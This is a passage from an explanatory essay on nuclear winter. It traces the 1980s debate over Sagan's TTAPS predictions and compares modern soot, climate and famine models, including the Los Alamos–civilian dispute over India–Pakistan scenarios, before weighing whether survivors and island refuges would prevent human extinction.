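Much of this rested on the 100-megaton war, with its thousand small explosions and high share of smoke. Sagan put the critical amount of smoke at about 100 Tg, released more or less at once. The number of warheads needed to produce that much depends on which cities burn, how much fuel they contain and how much of it turns to soot, and nobody knew these to within a factor of three. Sagan acknowledged the uncertainty and concluded that a prudent government would assume a threshold below 500 warheads. That is a reasonable safety margin, but it meant that doubts about the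 science could only strengthen his case for disarmament.

### Teller's appeal to uncertainty

Edward Teller, who had once asked whether a bomb might ignite the air, became Sagan's best-known opponent. Sagan had opened his *Foreign Affairs* article by quoting Teller's 1947 statement that a future atomic war might "endanger the survival of man", and had thanked Teller among those who discussed or reviewed a draft. By then Teller was a leading figure at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, and strongly supported American nuclear superiority. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, writes that Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer" but did not directly contradict the prediction of cooling. Teller argued that there were too many uncertainties for anyone to know what a war would do to the climate.

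Scientists at Teller's own laboratory had also found large effects. In a 1983 internal study, they calculated that a full-scale war could cut sunlight at the surface of the Northern Hemisphere by 90 per cent or more and cool the continents by up to 30 °C.

A committee of the US National Research Council examined the same uncertainties and reached a different conclusion. The Department of Defense had asked for the study early in 1983. The committee's members included Turco, Toon and Birks, as well as Michael McElroy and Jonathan Katz, both of whom Seitz later quoted as scoffing at the TTAPS work (McElroy's comment was "They stacked the deck"). The study's summary survives in a copy that Knox (1984), a Livermore scientist, sent to Teller and other colleagues.

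The committee assumed a war of 6,500 megatons, including 1,500 megatons on targets in or near about 1,000 of the largest urban areas. For each uncertain quantity, it used a value near the middle of a wide range. The share of burned material that became smoke, for instance, could be anywhere from 1 to 6 per cent. The committee also assumed that rain and condensation in the rising plumes would immediately remove half of the smoke from city fires, though there was little evidence for or against this. It would not endorse any particular temperature estimate. But it saw a "clear possibility" of severe effects across much of the northern temperate zone, unless the true values lay near the mild end of their ranges or it had missed some moderating effect.

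Some reviewers of the draft wanted the committee to say only that nobody could yet calculate the effects, which is close to Teller's position. The committee refused, partly because readers would have mistaken a report without conclusions for a refutation. It was right to refuse, because uncertainty about whether a war would cause a deep freeze is equal reason to doubt those who say it would and those who plan as though it wouldn't. Knox thought the committee had played down the uncertainty about smoke from fires "a bit", but was relieved that the report was as good as it was. The committee's task did not include studying the effects on living things, so its report gave no support to the claim of extinction.

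Congress then ordered the Pentagon to assess the research. In its 1985 report, which Scouras and colleagues quote, the Pentagon said that the possible effects on climate only strengthened the existing policy "that nuclear war must be prevented". It rejected the idea that fear of a nuclear winter would restrain Soviet leaders: "we cannot lower our standards for deterrence because of any such hope." It also complained that Soviet scientists merely repeated American analysis and that Moscow used it for propaganda. The Pentagon concluded that the arsenals should stay, although Sagan had concluded from the same research that they must shrink by nine-tenths.

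### The charge of advocacy

Sagan's critics objected to the publicity as much as to the physics. Seitz reported that the organisers paid an $80,000 retainer to a public relations firm before scientists began reviewing the work, and that in the 1984 fiscal year they spent more on video and advertising than on the science. The main review took place at a closed meeting in April 1983, and the *Science* paper referred readers to 136 pages of supporting data that were still "in preparation". In Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), Porter, who had worked on the publicity, suggested that the American invasion of Grenada had helped because reporters came back from it short of news and nuclear winter gave them something to write about.

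Some of the complaints came from people who favoured arms control. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology chaired the Council for a Livable World, which campaigned against nuclear weapons. Sagan had thanked him too, but Rathjens called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public that he could remember. Seitz presented another famous remark, that the research had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity", as the verdict of the journal *Nature*. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), itself a critical piece, instead attributes it to the climatologist Kerry Emanuel, writing in that journal.

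Sagan defended the results on the grounds that more than 100 scientists in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union had scrutinised them, and that other groups had made half a dozen calculations that agreed with them. He was also open about his politics. In his *Foreign Affairs* article, he sets out the science first and then argues for disarmament under a separate heading. Ross adds that the critics had their own interests, since the weapons laboratories stood to gain from the arms build-up that nuclear winter called into question. Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, concluded that politics had influenced both the criticisms of the models and some of the models' assumptions.

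The criticism of Sagan's claim about extinction is fair, because he gave millions of readers a stronger version of it than his co-authors were willing to print, before other scientists could read the papers. The criticism is less fair to the climate research, which other groups could check by building better models, as several had by 1986.

### Oceans, seasons and rain

Seitz compared the planet in the TTAPS model to a "featureless, bone-dry billiard ball". It had no seas, winds or seasons, and constant sunlight at a third of full strength replaced day and night. A thick layer of soot simply appeared above it. Scouras and colleagues report similar criticisms from scientists, who also faulted the model for ignoring feedbacks and for treating the removal of smoke by rain crudely.

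Each omission affected the predicted cooling. Oceans cool slowly, and winds carry their warmth inland. Sagan had made an exception for coasts, but the model did not include this warming in the interiors of continents. Smoke cools the ground by blocking sunlight, so it cools northern lands much less in January, when they get little sun and are already cold, than in July. Rain washes smoke out of the lowest few kilometres of the atmosphere within days or weeks, and because it falls unevenly, it leaves gaps that let sunlight reach the ground.

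Seitz went too far when he likened the TTAPS result to 40 coin tosses that all had to come up heads, because a single wrong guess would not necessarily destroy the result. Too much smoke in one step could offset too little in another, and some of the physics missing from the study could have made the winter longer. Sunlight heats dark smoke and makes it rise. If the smoke rises above the weather, rain can no longer remove it and the cold lasts much longer. The National Research Council's committee listed the continued rise of sun-heated smoke among the questions most in need of study.

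Three-dimensional models represent latitude and longitude as well as height. Scouras and colleagues count several from the Cold War years that agreed with the early predictions and several that showed much less cooling. The milder results had more influence because of Thompson and Schneider (1986), *Nuclear winter reappraised*. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider worked at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, and their model included oceans, seasons and moving smoke. They wrote, in a passage that Seitz quotes, that the "global apocalyptic conclusions" of the original hypothesis now had "a vanishingly low level of probability".

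Seitz also reports that at a meeting that February, Schneider said July temperatures in the middle of the United States might be somewhat above 50 °F (10 °C) after a severe war of 6,500 megatons. The normal July average there is around 24 °C, so this would be a fall of up to 14 °C, about a third of the fall in the TTAPS baseline. People began to speak of a "nuclear autumn". Crops do not ripen when July is as cold as autumn, so the cooling would be more harmful than the name suggests. Thompson and Schneider still warned that the climatic effects could cause hunger far from the fighting.

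Seitz announced that the theory was dead and wrote that the worst case was now warmer than the cool months in Palm Beach. A year earlier, an international body of scientists, the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), had reached nearly the opposite view. About 300 scientists from more than 30 countries spent three years on its study. Barrie Pittock, who had objected to Martin's remarks about psychology, was the lead author of the first volume. The scientists concluded that failed harvests could kill more people worldwide than the explosions, including many in countries that took no part in the war. In *Nuclear Winter*, a letter to the magazine *The Scientist*, Malone claimed that the study had settled the scientific question in 1985, but estimates of how cold it would get went on changing for years.

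The original five scientists also lowered their forecast of the cooling in Turco, Toon and colleagues (1990), *Climate and Smoke*, after reviewing the research of the intervening years, but they did not withdraw the theory. The headline of Browne's (1990) report, *Nuclear winter theorists pull back*, was accurate about the temperature forecast.

### The Kuwait oil fires

A year later, scientists were able to observe smoke on a very large scale when Iraqi troops retreating from Kuwait set fire to more than 600 oil wells in January and February 1991. Sagan and others had warned that the smoke might climb high enough to spread across southern Asia and damage its harvests. *Nuclear winter* (2019), an online encyclopedia article, notes that this prediction failed. The smoke blocked out daylight near the wells and cooled the ground beneath it, but most of it stayed in the lower atmosphere and came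 down within days or weeks. Sagan later acknowledged that little of it had reached the stratosphere and that Asia had escaped the damage.

The failure showed that smoke does not always rise by itself high enough to do lasting harm, and that Sagan had been too confident that it would. But the Kuwait fires were a poor test of nuclear winter. The wells were separate fires in a desert, and they burned for months, until crews capped the last of them in November. A nuclear war would set whole cities alight within hours. Some of those fires might merge into firestorms, whose powerful updraughts can push smoke much higher than a burning well can. Sagan's threshold of 100 Tg was also based on smoke entering the air more or less at once. Scientists learned almost nothing from Kuwait about how much soot a burning city gives off or how high it rises, and models since 2007 still differ on both.

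### Which claim lost ground

By 1991 the case for extinction was much weaker than in 1983, but the case for a global catastrophe had weakened far less, because a catastrophe requires less cooling. Sagan's informants thought a fall of 12 to 15 degrees would wipe out American wheat and corn, and Schneider's much milder forecast still came close to that. An earlier National Research Council study had found that a fall of one degree, a fortieth of the TTAPS baseline, would nearly end wheat growing in Canada. These estimates were rough, and a cold spell of a few weeks does less harm than one that lasts for years. Still, hundreds of millions of people could starve even if the original temperature estimates were wrong by a wide margin.

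The extinction claim had no such room for error. It required cooling close to what the first studies predicted, over most of the planet, for long enough to kill even the people in the places best able to withstand it. Better models predicted less cooling, and there had never been much evidence of harm to the Southern Hemisphere. The claim's remaining support was the biologists' suspicion that several stresses might be worse in combination, which nobody had confirmed or refuted.

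Sagan's claim that extinction was a "real possibility" therefore looked weaker by the end of the decade. The biologists' statement that extinction "cannot be excluded" is still defensible, mainly because it is so vague that it would be true whether the chance was one in ten or one in a million. In *The Risk of Nuclear Winter*, Baum (2015) thinks the possibility deserves to be taken seriously but admits that he has no good answer to how likely it is.

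## What do today's nuclear winter models show, and why do they disagree?

Research on nuclear winter almost stopped when the Cold War ended. It resumed in 2007, when a group that included Turco and Toon, two of the original five, used modern climate models to study a war between India and Pakistan. Most modellers now agree that a large amount of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the whole planet for years. They disagree about how much soot burning cities would send that high. For a war with 100 small weapons, estimates range from very little to about 5 Tg.

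### From warheads to harvests

A nuclear winter forecast is a chain of estimates, so an error in one carries through to the result. The first estimates are how many weapons explode, how large they are and what they hit, all of which depend on human decisions that no physical model can predict. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study ordered by the US Congress, proposed four wars as starting points for future modelling, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. The National Research Council's 1985 study had assumed 25,100.

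The area that burns is also uncertain. Toon, Turco and colleagues (2007) assumed in *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts* that each 15-kiloton weapon would burn 13 square kilometres, because that much of Hiroshima burned. Nagasaki suffered a larger explosion but no firestorm, probably because of its hills. Nobody understands well how the blast affects the fire. It can blow out flames, but it also breaks gas lines and leaves smouldering rubble that can start new fires.

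The amount of fuel in that area is harder to estimate. Toon and colleagues started from about 11 tonnes of burnable material per person, a figure for rich countries around 1980, and multiplied it by population density. For poorer countries they suggested roughly half as much per person, judging by evidence such as the number of cars and the weight of household waste. They had no detailed surveys of the crowded city centres they were studying.

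Different fuels produce different amounts of soot. In Toon and colleagues' figures, wood turns about 1 per cent of its mass into soot, petroleum products 6 per cent, plastics 8 per cent and asphalt roofing 10 per cent. The figure for wood could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2 per cent. Fires also give off paler organic smoke, and the ratio of soot to organic smoke affects how much sunlight the smoke absorbs and how long it stays in the atmosphere.

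Lofting, the rise of smoke to heights where rain cannot remove it, happens in two stages. The fire's heat first carries smoke upwards, while rain that forms in the same column washes some of it out. Sunlight then lifts the remaining smoke into the stratosphere. The fire contributes much more to lofting than the bomb does. Toon and colleagues calculated that the Hiroshima fires released over a thousand times as much heat as the explosion. The recent studies differ most over whether smoke from a burning city would rise above the rain.

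Once soot reaches the stratosphere, winds spread it over both hemispheres. How long it stays depends on the size of the particles and the height they reach. Modellers express this as an e-folding time, the time it takes for the amount of soot to drop to about 37 per cent of its initial value. Mills, Toon and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, calculated 8.7 years, compared with 4 to 6.5 years in previous studies. After a decade, 1.6 Tg of an initial 5 Tg would remain with an e-folding time of 8.7 years, but only 0.4 Tg with one of 4 years.

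A climate model then calculates how much the loss of sunlight cools the surface and reduces rainfall. The National Academies committee had more confidence in this step than in most of the others, though it noted that modellers know little about how clouds behave in air so full of soot.

The last step is modelling the harvest. In *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a review of the field, Jehn (2026) points out that nobody has calibrated crop models for the dim light of a nuclear winter. Trials in growth chambers are under way. Farmers would also run short of fertiliser and pesticides. One estimate that Jehn cites is that these shortages could cut production by up to 70 per cent, partly in addition to the losses from the cold.

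### A soot estimate for 100 weapons

The figures in Toon and colleagues' paper are enough for a rough estimate of the soot from 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each:

- **Area:** 100 weapons × 13 square kilometres = 1,300 square kilometres, or 1.3 × 10¹³ square centimetres.
- **Fuel:** at 16 grams per square centimetre, the load they assumed for Hiroshima, 208 Tg burns.
- **Soot:** about 2 per cent of the fuel becomes soot, which gives 4.2 Tg.
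- **Lofting:** rain in the smoke columns removes a fifth, and 3.3 Tg remains.

Mills and colleagues used 5 Tg for a war of this size. By the same arithmetic, that would require about 24 grams of fuel per square centimetre, which is plausible if the attackers target the most crowded districts.

The four-fifths that escapes the rain is an assumption, which Toon and colleagues took from earlier research and supported with observations of forest fires. Changing that fraction and nothing else gives:

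| Share of soot lofted above the rain | Soot that stays up |
|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 3.3 Tg |
| 50 per cent | 2.1 Tg |
| 20 per cent | 0.8 Tg |
| 5 per cent | 0.2 Tg |

The amount of soot that stays up falls by a factor of 16, even though the war, the cities and the fires are the same. In a real fire, the share that stays up would also depend on the fuel, because a heavier load burns hotter and drives the smoke higher. The fuel load therefore affects both how much soot there is and how far it rises, so a large error in estimating it will cause a large error in the modelled climate.

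### The dispute over India and Pakistan

*Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007) was the first study to simulate a regional nuclear war with a modern climate model. The simulations showed years of cooling and reduced rainfall, partly because strong subtropical sunlight lifted the smoke especially high.

Mills and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2014 using a more complete model that included the ocean, sea ice and the chemistry of the upper atmosphere. In their scenario, India and Pakistan each detonated 50 weapons on the other's cities. They placed 5 Tg of soot directly in the air over the two countries rather than simulating the fires. The soot started between about 9 and 13.5 kilometres up, a height they took from simulations of the wartime firestorm in Hamburg and from a large Canadian forest fire. Within a couple of weeks, 60 to 70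 per cent of it had reached the stratosphere. According to Scouras and colleagues, the average surface temperature fell by about 1.1 °C in the first year and by 1.6 °C at its lowest, after five years. Frosts shortened the growing season by up to 40 days in some farming regions, and the ozone layer over populated areas thinned by 20 to 50 per cent.

Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018), at the US nuclear weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, modelled the same war in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*. They reached the opposite conclusion, as none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. They simulated the fireball and the burning city to find out how high the soot would rise. The fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, not far short of Mills and colleagues' figure, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres. Most of it was below 9 kilometres, where rain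 removed 78 per cent within two months. Any effect on global temperature faded into normal variation after five years.

The Los Alamos team also ran the climate model with 5 Tg of soot placed at the height that Mills and colleagues had chosen, and got similar cooling. Since both teams used the same climate model, this shows only that their disagreement came from how they treated the fire, not from the climate model.

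*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess 2020) compares the two designs in detail. The Los Alamos team modelled a suburb of Atlanta, for which it had good data on buildings and vegetation. Robock, Toon and their colleague Charles Bardeen objected in a 2019 comment. They calculated that the simulated area held 0.91 grams of fuel per square centimetre, and that the part directly under the bomb held only 0.14. By a common rule, a firestorm needs at least 4 grams per square centimetre, and every city in the Mills scenario was above that. They also criticised the team for assuming dry, stable air, which leaves out the extra lift that smoke gains when water vapour condenses in the rising column. The simulation covered only 40 minutes, while the fires in Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for hours.

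The Los Alamos team responded in Reisner, Koo and colleagues (2019), *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* They agreed that their simulation had not produced a firestorm and that condensation needed more research, but noted that extra moisture might also bring more rain. They reran the simulation with more fuel. Soot roughly doubled at 4 grams per square centimetre but rose only about sixfold at 72 grams, because the fire ran short of oxygen. They defended the simulation's short duration by arguing that paper and other light fuels burn first and produce most of the soot that can rise high. They also argued that a firestorm was unlikely because Indian and Pakistani cities are mostly concrete, which the blast would turn into rubble that smothers the flames.

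In its reply, the Los Alamos team also acknowledged that it had counted all the burned fuel as soot and that this overstated the amount of soot by a factor of 10 to 100. The two studies' totals, 3.7 and 5 Tg, are close partly by accident, because the Los Alamos team started with much less fuel but assumed that a far larger share of it became soot.

At Livermore, the other weapons laboratory in the dispute, Wagman and colleagues (2020) simulated the fires as the Los Alamos team had, but varied the amount of fuel in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. When 1 gram per square centimetre burned, rain soon removed the soot and the average global climate was unaffected. When 16 grams per square centimetre burned in 100 simultaneous fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, the soot reached the stratosphere and the surface cooled, by 1 to 1.5 °C according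 to ZME Science. The effect on sunlight lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations.

| | Mills and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues, 2018 | Wagman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel (grams per square centimetre) | Above 4 in every city | About 0.9 | 1 and 16 |
| How they set the height of the soot | Chosen from past fires | Simulated fire | Simulated fire |
| Cooling | 1.1 °C, then 1.6 °C | Small, within five years | None at 1 gram, 1 to 1.5 °C at 16 |

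The critics of the Los Alamos study are right that results from a suburb with so little fuel hardly apply to central Karachi or Mumbai. But Mills and colleagues only assumed that those cities would produce firestorms, and the cooling that Wagman and colleagues found depends on the same assumption. The atomic bombings caused a firestorm in Hiroshima, which was largely wooden, but not in Nagasaki. Hess reports that Reisner's later simulations of 100-kiloton explosions over Los Angeles and Chicago did not produce a firestorm either. Global cooling of a degree or more from this war looks possible but far from certain.

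### Larger wars

The doubt over lofting matters less in a war between the United States and Russia, because there would be much more to burn. Most modellers assume that such a war would put 150 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere. In 2007 Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov ran this case on a NASA climate model. In their simulation, the planet cooled by 7 to 8 °C for several years and was still 4 °C colder than normal after a decade. Ross quotes their view that this cooling would match or exceed that of the coldest part of the last ice age, 18,000 years ago.

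Joshua Coupe, Bardeen, Robock and Toon repeated the 150 Tg case in 2019 with a newer model that let the soot particles grow and fall out. The soot came down sooner than in the 2007 simulation, but the cooling in the first few years was greater. In both simulations, much of the Northern Hemisphere stayed below freezing in summer. This agreement supports the climate calculation, but it doesn't test the 150 Tg figure, which both teams assumed. In 1990 Turco and colleagues had considered anything from 20 to 290 Tg plausible for a full-scale war.

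Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025) studied the low end of that range in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*. They injected 12 to 24 Tg of soot over the United States and Russia in a Canadian climate model that nobody had used for this purpose. In every case, more than two-thirds of the soot stayed below about 15 kilometres and came down within a year. Doubling the injection from 12 to 24 Tg raised the peak amount of soot above that height from 2.0 to 5.2 Tg, because a thicker cloud absorbs more sunlight and rises higher.

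With 24 Tg, the surface was 0.6 °C colder than normal in the first two months but, surprisingly, only 0.1 °C colder the following summer, and with 12 Tg that summer was almost 0.4 °C warmer than normal. The hot soot layer was heating the ground. A long cooling followed, averaging 0.6 °C in years 6 to 15 with 24 Tg and 0.2 °C with 12 Tg.

Mills and colleagues found 1.1 °C of cooling in the first year from only 5 Tg of soot. The Canadian team's result probably differs partly because the team released its soot in January over northern countries, where weak winter sun gives it little lift. The team's model also represents the stratosphere coarsely, and it became unstable above about 40 Tg. Even so, the Canadian result is a reason not to treat the climate link as settled for wars of this size, because it came from an independent model and such tests are rare. Jehn notes that a small number of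 researchers have done most of the work and that many of the studies use the same underlying data.

### From cold to famine

In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated how many people would go hungry at different levels of soot. They fed the temperatures, rainfall and sunlight from earlier climate simulations into models of crops and fisheries, then compared the food left in each country with what its people need. These are their figures for the end of the second year after the war:

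| Soot | War | People without food | Share of the population studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 255 million | 4 per cent |
| 16 Tg | 250 weapons of 15 kilotons | 926 million | 14 per cent |
| 27 Tg | 250 weapons of 50 kilotons | 1.4 billion | 21 per cent |
| 37 Tg | 250 weapons of 100 kilotons | 2.1 billion | 31 per cent |
| 47 Tg | 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | 2.5 billion | 37 per cent |
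| 150 Tg | 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 5.3 billion | 80 per cent |

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last describes a war between Russia and the United States with its allies. The death toll in every row is far above the 10 million threshold for a global catastrophe, and in every row but the first it is also above the threshold of 10 per cent of humanity.

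The table's figures depend on assumptions about what people do after the war. Xia and colleagues assumed that international food trade stops completely. In their model, countries give people half of the grain now fed to animals, but farmers make few other changes, such as moving hardier crops to new regions. Within each country, as many people as possible get just enough food to survive and the rest get none. That last assumption is optimistic, since spreading the same food more evenly could leave more people below the minimum.

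Morgan Rivers and colleagues made nearly the opposite assumptions in 2024. They concluded that the world could prevent many of the famine deaths, and potentially all of them, if trade continued and countries quickly turned to cold-tolerant crops, seaweed, greenhouses and protein grown in industrial tanks. Jehn considers this physically possible but sees no clear plan for keeping trade going after a nuclear war, and notes that a much smaller shock in 2007 and 2008 set off a chain of export bans on rice. Jehn wrote the review with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a group that develops emergency foods and so has a reason to stress their potential. The two studies are best read as limits, since the first assumes that governments barely respond and the second assumes a degree of cooperation that would be remarkable even in peacetime.

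Xia and colleagues' estimates also depend on the soot figures they started from. If the Los Alamos team is right about Indian and Pakistani cities, the famine in the first row mostly disappears, and the next four rows shrink as well. But even if only a tenth of the last row's 150 Tg reached the upper atmosphere, that 15 Tg would still correspond to roughly 900 million people without food, unless the cooling from that amount is as mild as in the Canadian model.

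### The National Academies report and the UN panel

In the defence authorisation act for 2021, Congress asked the National Academies to review the whole chain. The committee, whose members had access to classified information for part of the work, published its conclusions in June 2025. It did no modelling of its own and did not link its four war scenarios to particular outcomes, so its report contains no new estimate of cooling or deaths.

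The National Academies committee judged knowledge of the climate system's behaviour to be "relatively robust". Particles in the stratosphere last for years, and land cools quickly while oceans respond slowly and can stay cold for decades after the smoke has gone. As Ross summarises the research the committee reviewed, scientists largely agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole planet. Committee members said at the report's launch that only larger wars were likely to have such global effects and that the effects of smaller wars were "context dependent", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

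The committee left open how much soot would get there. It found the most uncertainty in the fires and their smoke, and in how ecosystems and societies would respond. It mostly avoided saying whether the Los Alamos team or its critics had the better case, but it objected to some of the war scenarios that earlier modellers had assumed. It said countries would probably use about half of their weapons and keep the rest in reserve, and its own largest scenario has fewer than half as many warheads as the one behind the 150 Tg figure.

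By the terms of its task, the study excluded radioactive fallout, so the committee's conclusions cover only part of the harm.

Its main recommendation was that US agencies organise a formal comparison of models, in which several teams simulate the same war and see where their results differ. Climate scientists have done this for global warming for decades. In February 2026, Jehn wrote that no such project existed for nuclear winter. The new 2026 research that Jehn describes examines the effects of the cold rather than its cause. One study found that frost would reach deep enough into the ground to disrupt drinking water across large parts of the Northern Hemisphere.

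In December 2024 the UN General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel to study the physical effects and social consequences of nuclear war, from the local to the planetary scale. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for it, and the United States abstained. Jehn wrote the 2026 review at the panel's invitation. The panel's report, due in 2027, will be the UN's first study of the subject since 1988.

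### Do the findings follow the institutions?

Ross, a historian, thinks the disagreement has more to do with who employs the scientists than with fuel. By his account, scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally find that nuclear war would disrupt the climate severely, while those at Los Alamos and Livermore generally find that it would not. Both laboratories design weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Sagan's argument against striking first, if it holds, weakens part of the case for those weapons. Ross also complains that the laboratories' scientists do not work with their civilian colleagues, and that they suggest others are politically motivated while overlooking their own employers' interests.

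Two Livermore studies count against the idea that employers decide the results. The NNSA helped to pay for the study by Wagman and colleagues, as it did for the Los Alamos study, yet Wagman and colleagues found global cooling from a war with only 100 small weapons. They got both of the rival answers in one laboratory by changing the fuel. The Lawrence Livermore Laboratory's internal *LLNL Study of the Global-Scale Physical Effects of a Nuclear Exchange* (1983), which found severe effects, is dated four months before the first nuclear winter paper came out in *Science*.

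A weaker form of Ross's argument still holds. An institution can affect what the public hears even when it does not affect what its scientists find. The 1983 report, for example, carried a notice forbidding anyone to distribute or cite it outside the laboratory without consent. An institution can also affect what its scientists choose to study. Hess reports that the Los Alamos team picked Atlanta partly because scientists at a weapons laboratory were reluctant to model a foreign city as a nuclear target. The suburb they modeled had little fuel, which contributed to their result. But the choice came from diplomatic caution, and there is no sign that it was meant to protect a first-strike policy.

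Ross's evidence of motive is thin. He relies on a talk that Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist at Los Alamos, gave to the National Academies committee in 2023. Dubey mentioned the implications for national security and said scientists should be "very even handed". Ross takes this as evidence of a preference for milder estimates, but it could as easily be ordinary advice to be careful.

The other side has interests too. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risks, gave Robock and Toon a grant that led to many of the recent papers on oceans, food and the economy. Such a foundation has less reason to keep funding research on a danger that turns out to be small. Robock and Toon have also drawn a political conclusion from their research, reviving Sagan's argument against a first strike under the name "self-assured destruction". Ross acknowledges that neither camp is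 politically neutral, but he closely examines the motives of only one. His own article appeared in the magazine of the Arms Control Association, which campaigns to reduce nuclear weapons.

None of this shows which estimate is wrong. Researchers can measure the most important assumption, the amount of fuel in a city, by surveying buildings. A more serious complaint against the Los Alamos study is that, according to Jehn, its data and code are not easily available, so outside researchers cannot repeat the simulation to find out how much of the result depends on the choice of Atlanta.

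## Could a nuclear war kill everyone or end civilisation for good?

In the highest famine estimate, a war that puts 150 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere leaves about 5.3 billion people without food and 1.3 billion with enough to live on. Humanity would die out only if nearly all of those 1.3 billion died too. Reducing their number to 5,000 would take more than five successive disasters, each killing nine in ten of the people still alive. Most researchers who have considered the question expect some people to survive, but are less sure that the survivors would rebuild civilisation.

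### The people a war would miss

The explosions could not reach everyone. In *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish assumed that each of the world's roughly 14,000 warheads had a yield of one megaton, about ten times the likely average, and would kill everyone in the 155 square kilometres where its blast would knock down houses. The blasts would then cover 2.17 million square kilometres, or about 1.5 per cent of the Earth's 149 million square kilometres of land. Ladish gives the land area as 510 million square kilometres, but that is the surface of the whole planet, including oceans.

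The slip matters more for cities. Ladish took urban land to be 2 per cent of the larger figure, or 10.2 million square kilometres, while another estimate puts it at only 1.9 million. On that estimate, megaton warheads spread perfectly evenly could flatten every city on Earth. Warheads of a more realistic 100 kilotons would destroy about 470,000 square kilometres, a quarter of the world's urban land. Even the megaton attack would miss more than a billion people in the countryside, and no nuclear state threatens the cities of every other country.

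Fallout could in principle spread further. Ladish calculates that if every warhead had a yield of one megaton and exploded at ground level, radiation strong enough to kill most unsheltered people could cover 112 million square kilometres, three-quarters of all land. But fallout is patchy and decays quickly, and attackers usually plan to explode weapons high above cities, which produces little local fallout. Nuclear tests in 1961 and 1962 released about 340 megatons above ground, and the average dose worldwide stayed far below natural background radiation.

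The remaining threats are cold and hunger. In the 150 Tg simulation that Ladish discusses, northern summers are 10 to 30 °C colder than normal, but the equator cools by only about 5 °C, so some farming could continue there. Luke Oman, who helped run that simulation, expected survivors to live mainly on fish and on crops grown with little fuel or fertiliser.

How people shared the food would also affect who survived. By Xia and colleagues' figures, a 150 Tg war would leave about 1,080 kilocalories of food per person per day, less than the roughly 1,140 a body uses at rest. If everyone took an equal share, everyone would slowly starve. In practice, those who grew the food or could defend it would mostly keep it, which would be terrible for everyone else but makes extinction less likely.

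A small group would not need much food. At about 0.6 kilograms of grain per person per day, 5,000 people would eat 11,000 tonnes in ten years, a fraction of what one large grain ship carries. The grain would have to stay dry and safe from thieves, and nobody can stay healthy on grain alone. Still, a group with a few years' supply would have time to find other food. According to *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, foods producible with existing technology in a nuclear winter could make up an adequate diet if production grew fast enough. The species would survive if even a few towns managed this.

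### Island refuges

Some countries might still feed themselves. In *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor*, Boyd and Wilson subtracted the losses that crop models predict from the food that island nations produced before the war. Even with 150 Tg of soot, five could provide at least 2,200 kilocalories per person per day: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. Australia could feed tens of millions of extra people.

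New Zealand normally exports several times as much food as its people eat, so it could lose much of its harvest and still feed everyone. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* reports that a severe nuclear winter could cool the country by up to 5 °C, and that studies of milder and harsher winters estimate crop losses of 8 to 61 per cent. With 3 °C of cooling, wheat in the Canterbury region would ripen about 40 days late, and grain in the far south might not ripen at all.

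A review of the wider literature also favours the Southern Hemisphere, which has no nuclear-armed states and a lot of ocean to slow the cooling. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, found that Australia was the country researchers most often identified as resilient to global catastrophes, though its alliance with the United States could make it a target. They warn that a small group of researchers wrote many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand, and that other countries, such as Uruguay, might look just as resilient if anyone studied them.

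*Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Turchin and Green) lists tsunamis and diseases carried by birds as weaknesses of islands. *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) recommends refuges that do not depend on the Earth's surface, such as underground shelters that grow their own food and recycle their waste. Such a refuge would be difficult to build, whereas the islands already exist and millions of people live on them.

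### How few people would be enough?

Estimates of the smallest population that could survive range from 22 people to several thousand, largely because researchers define survival differently. The figure of 22 comes from a simulation of a Mars settlement that had to maintain a population of at least ten for 28 years, according to *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth*. That is about one generation, so the result is weak evidence about long-term survival.

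Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, estimated that a Mars colony would need at least 110 people to have enough time for all the work of staying alive. Someone living alone would have to do every job, from growing food to making iron. People in a group can share buildings and machines, so the work per person falls as the group grows. Salotti also cites simulations by Marin and Beluffi that put the minimum at 98, based on inbreeding, infertility and accidents over many generations. Survivors of a nuclear war would have air to breathe and ruins to scavenge, but unlike colonists, they would not have planned their settlement.

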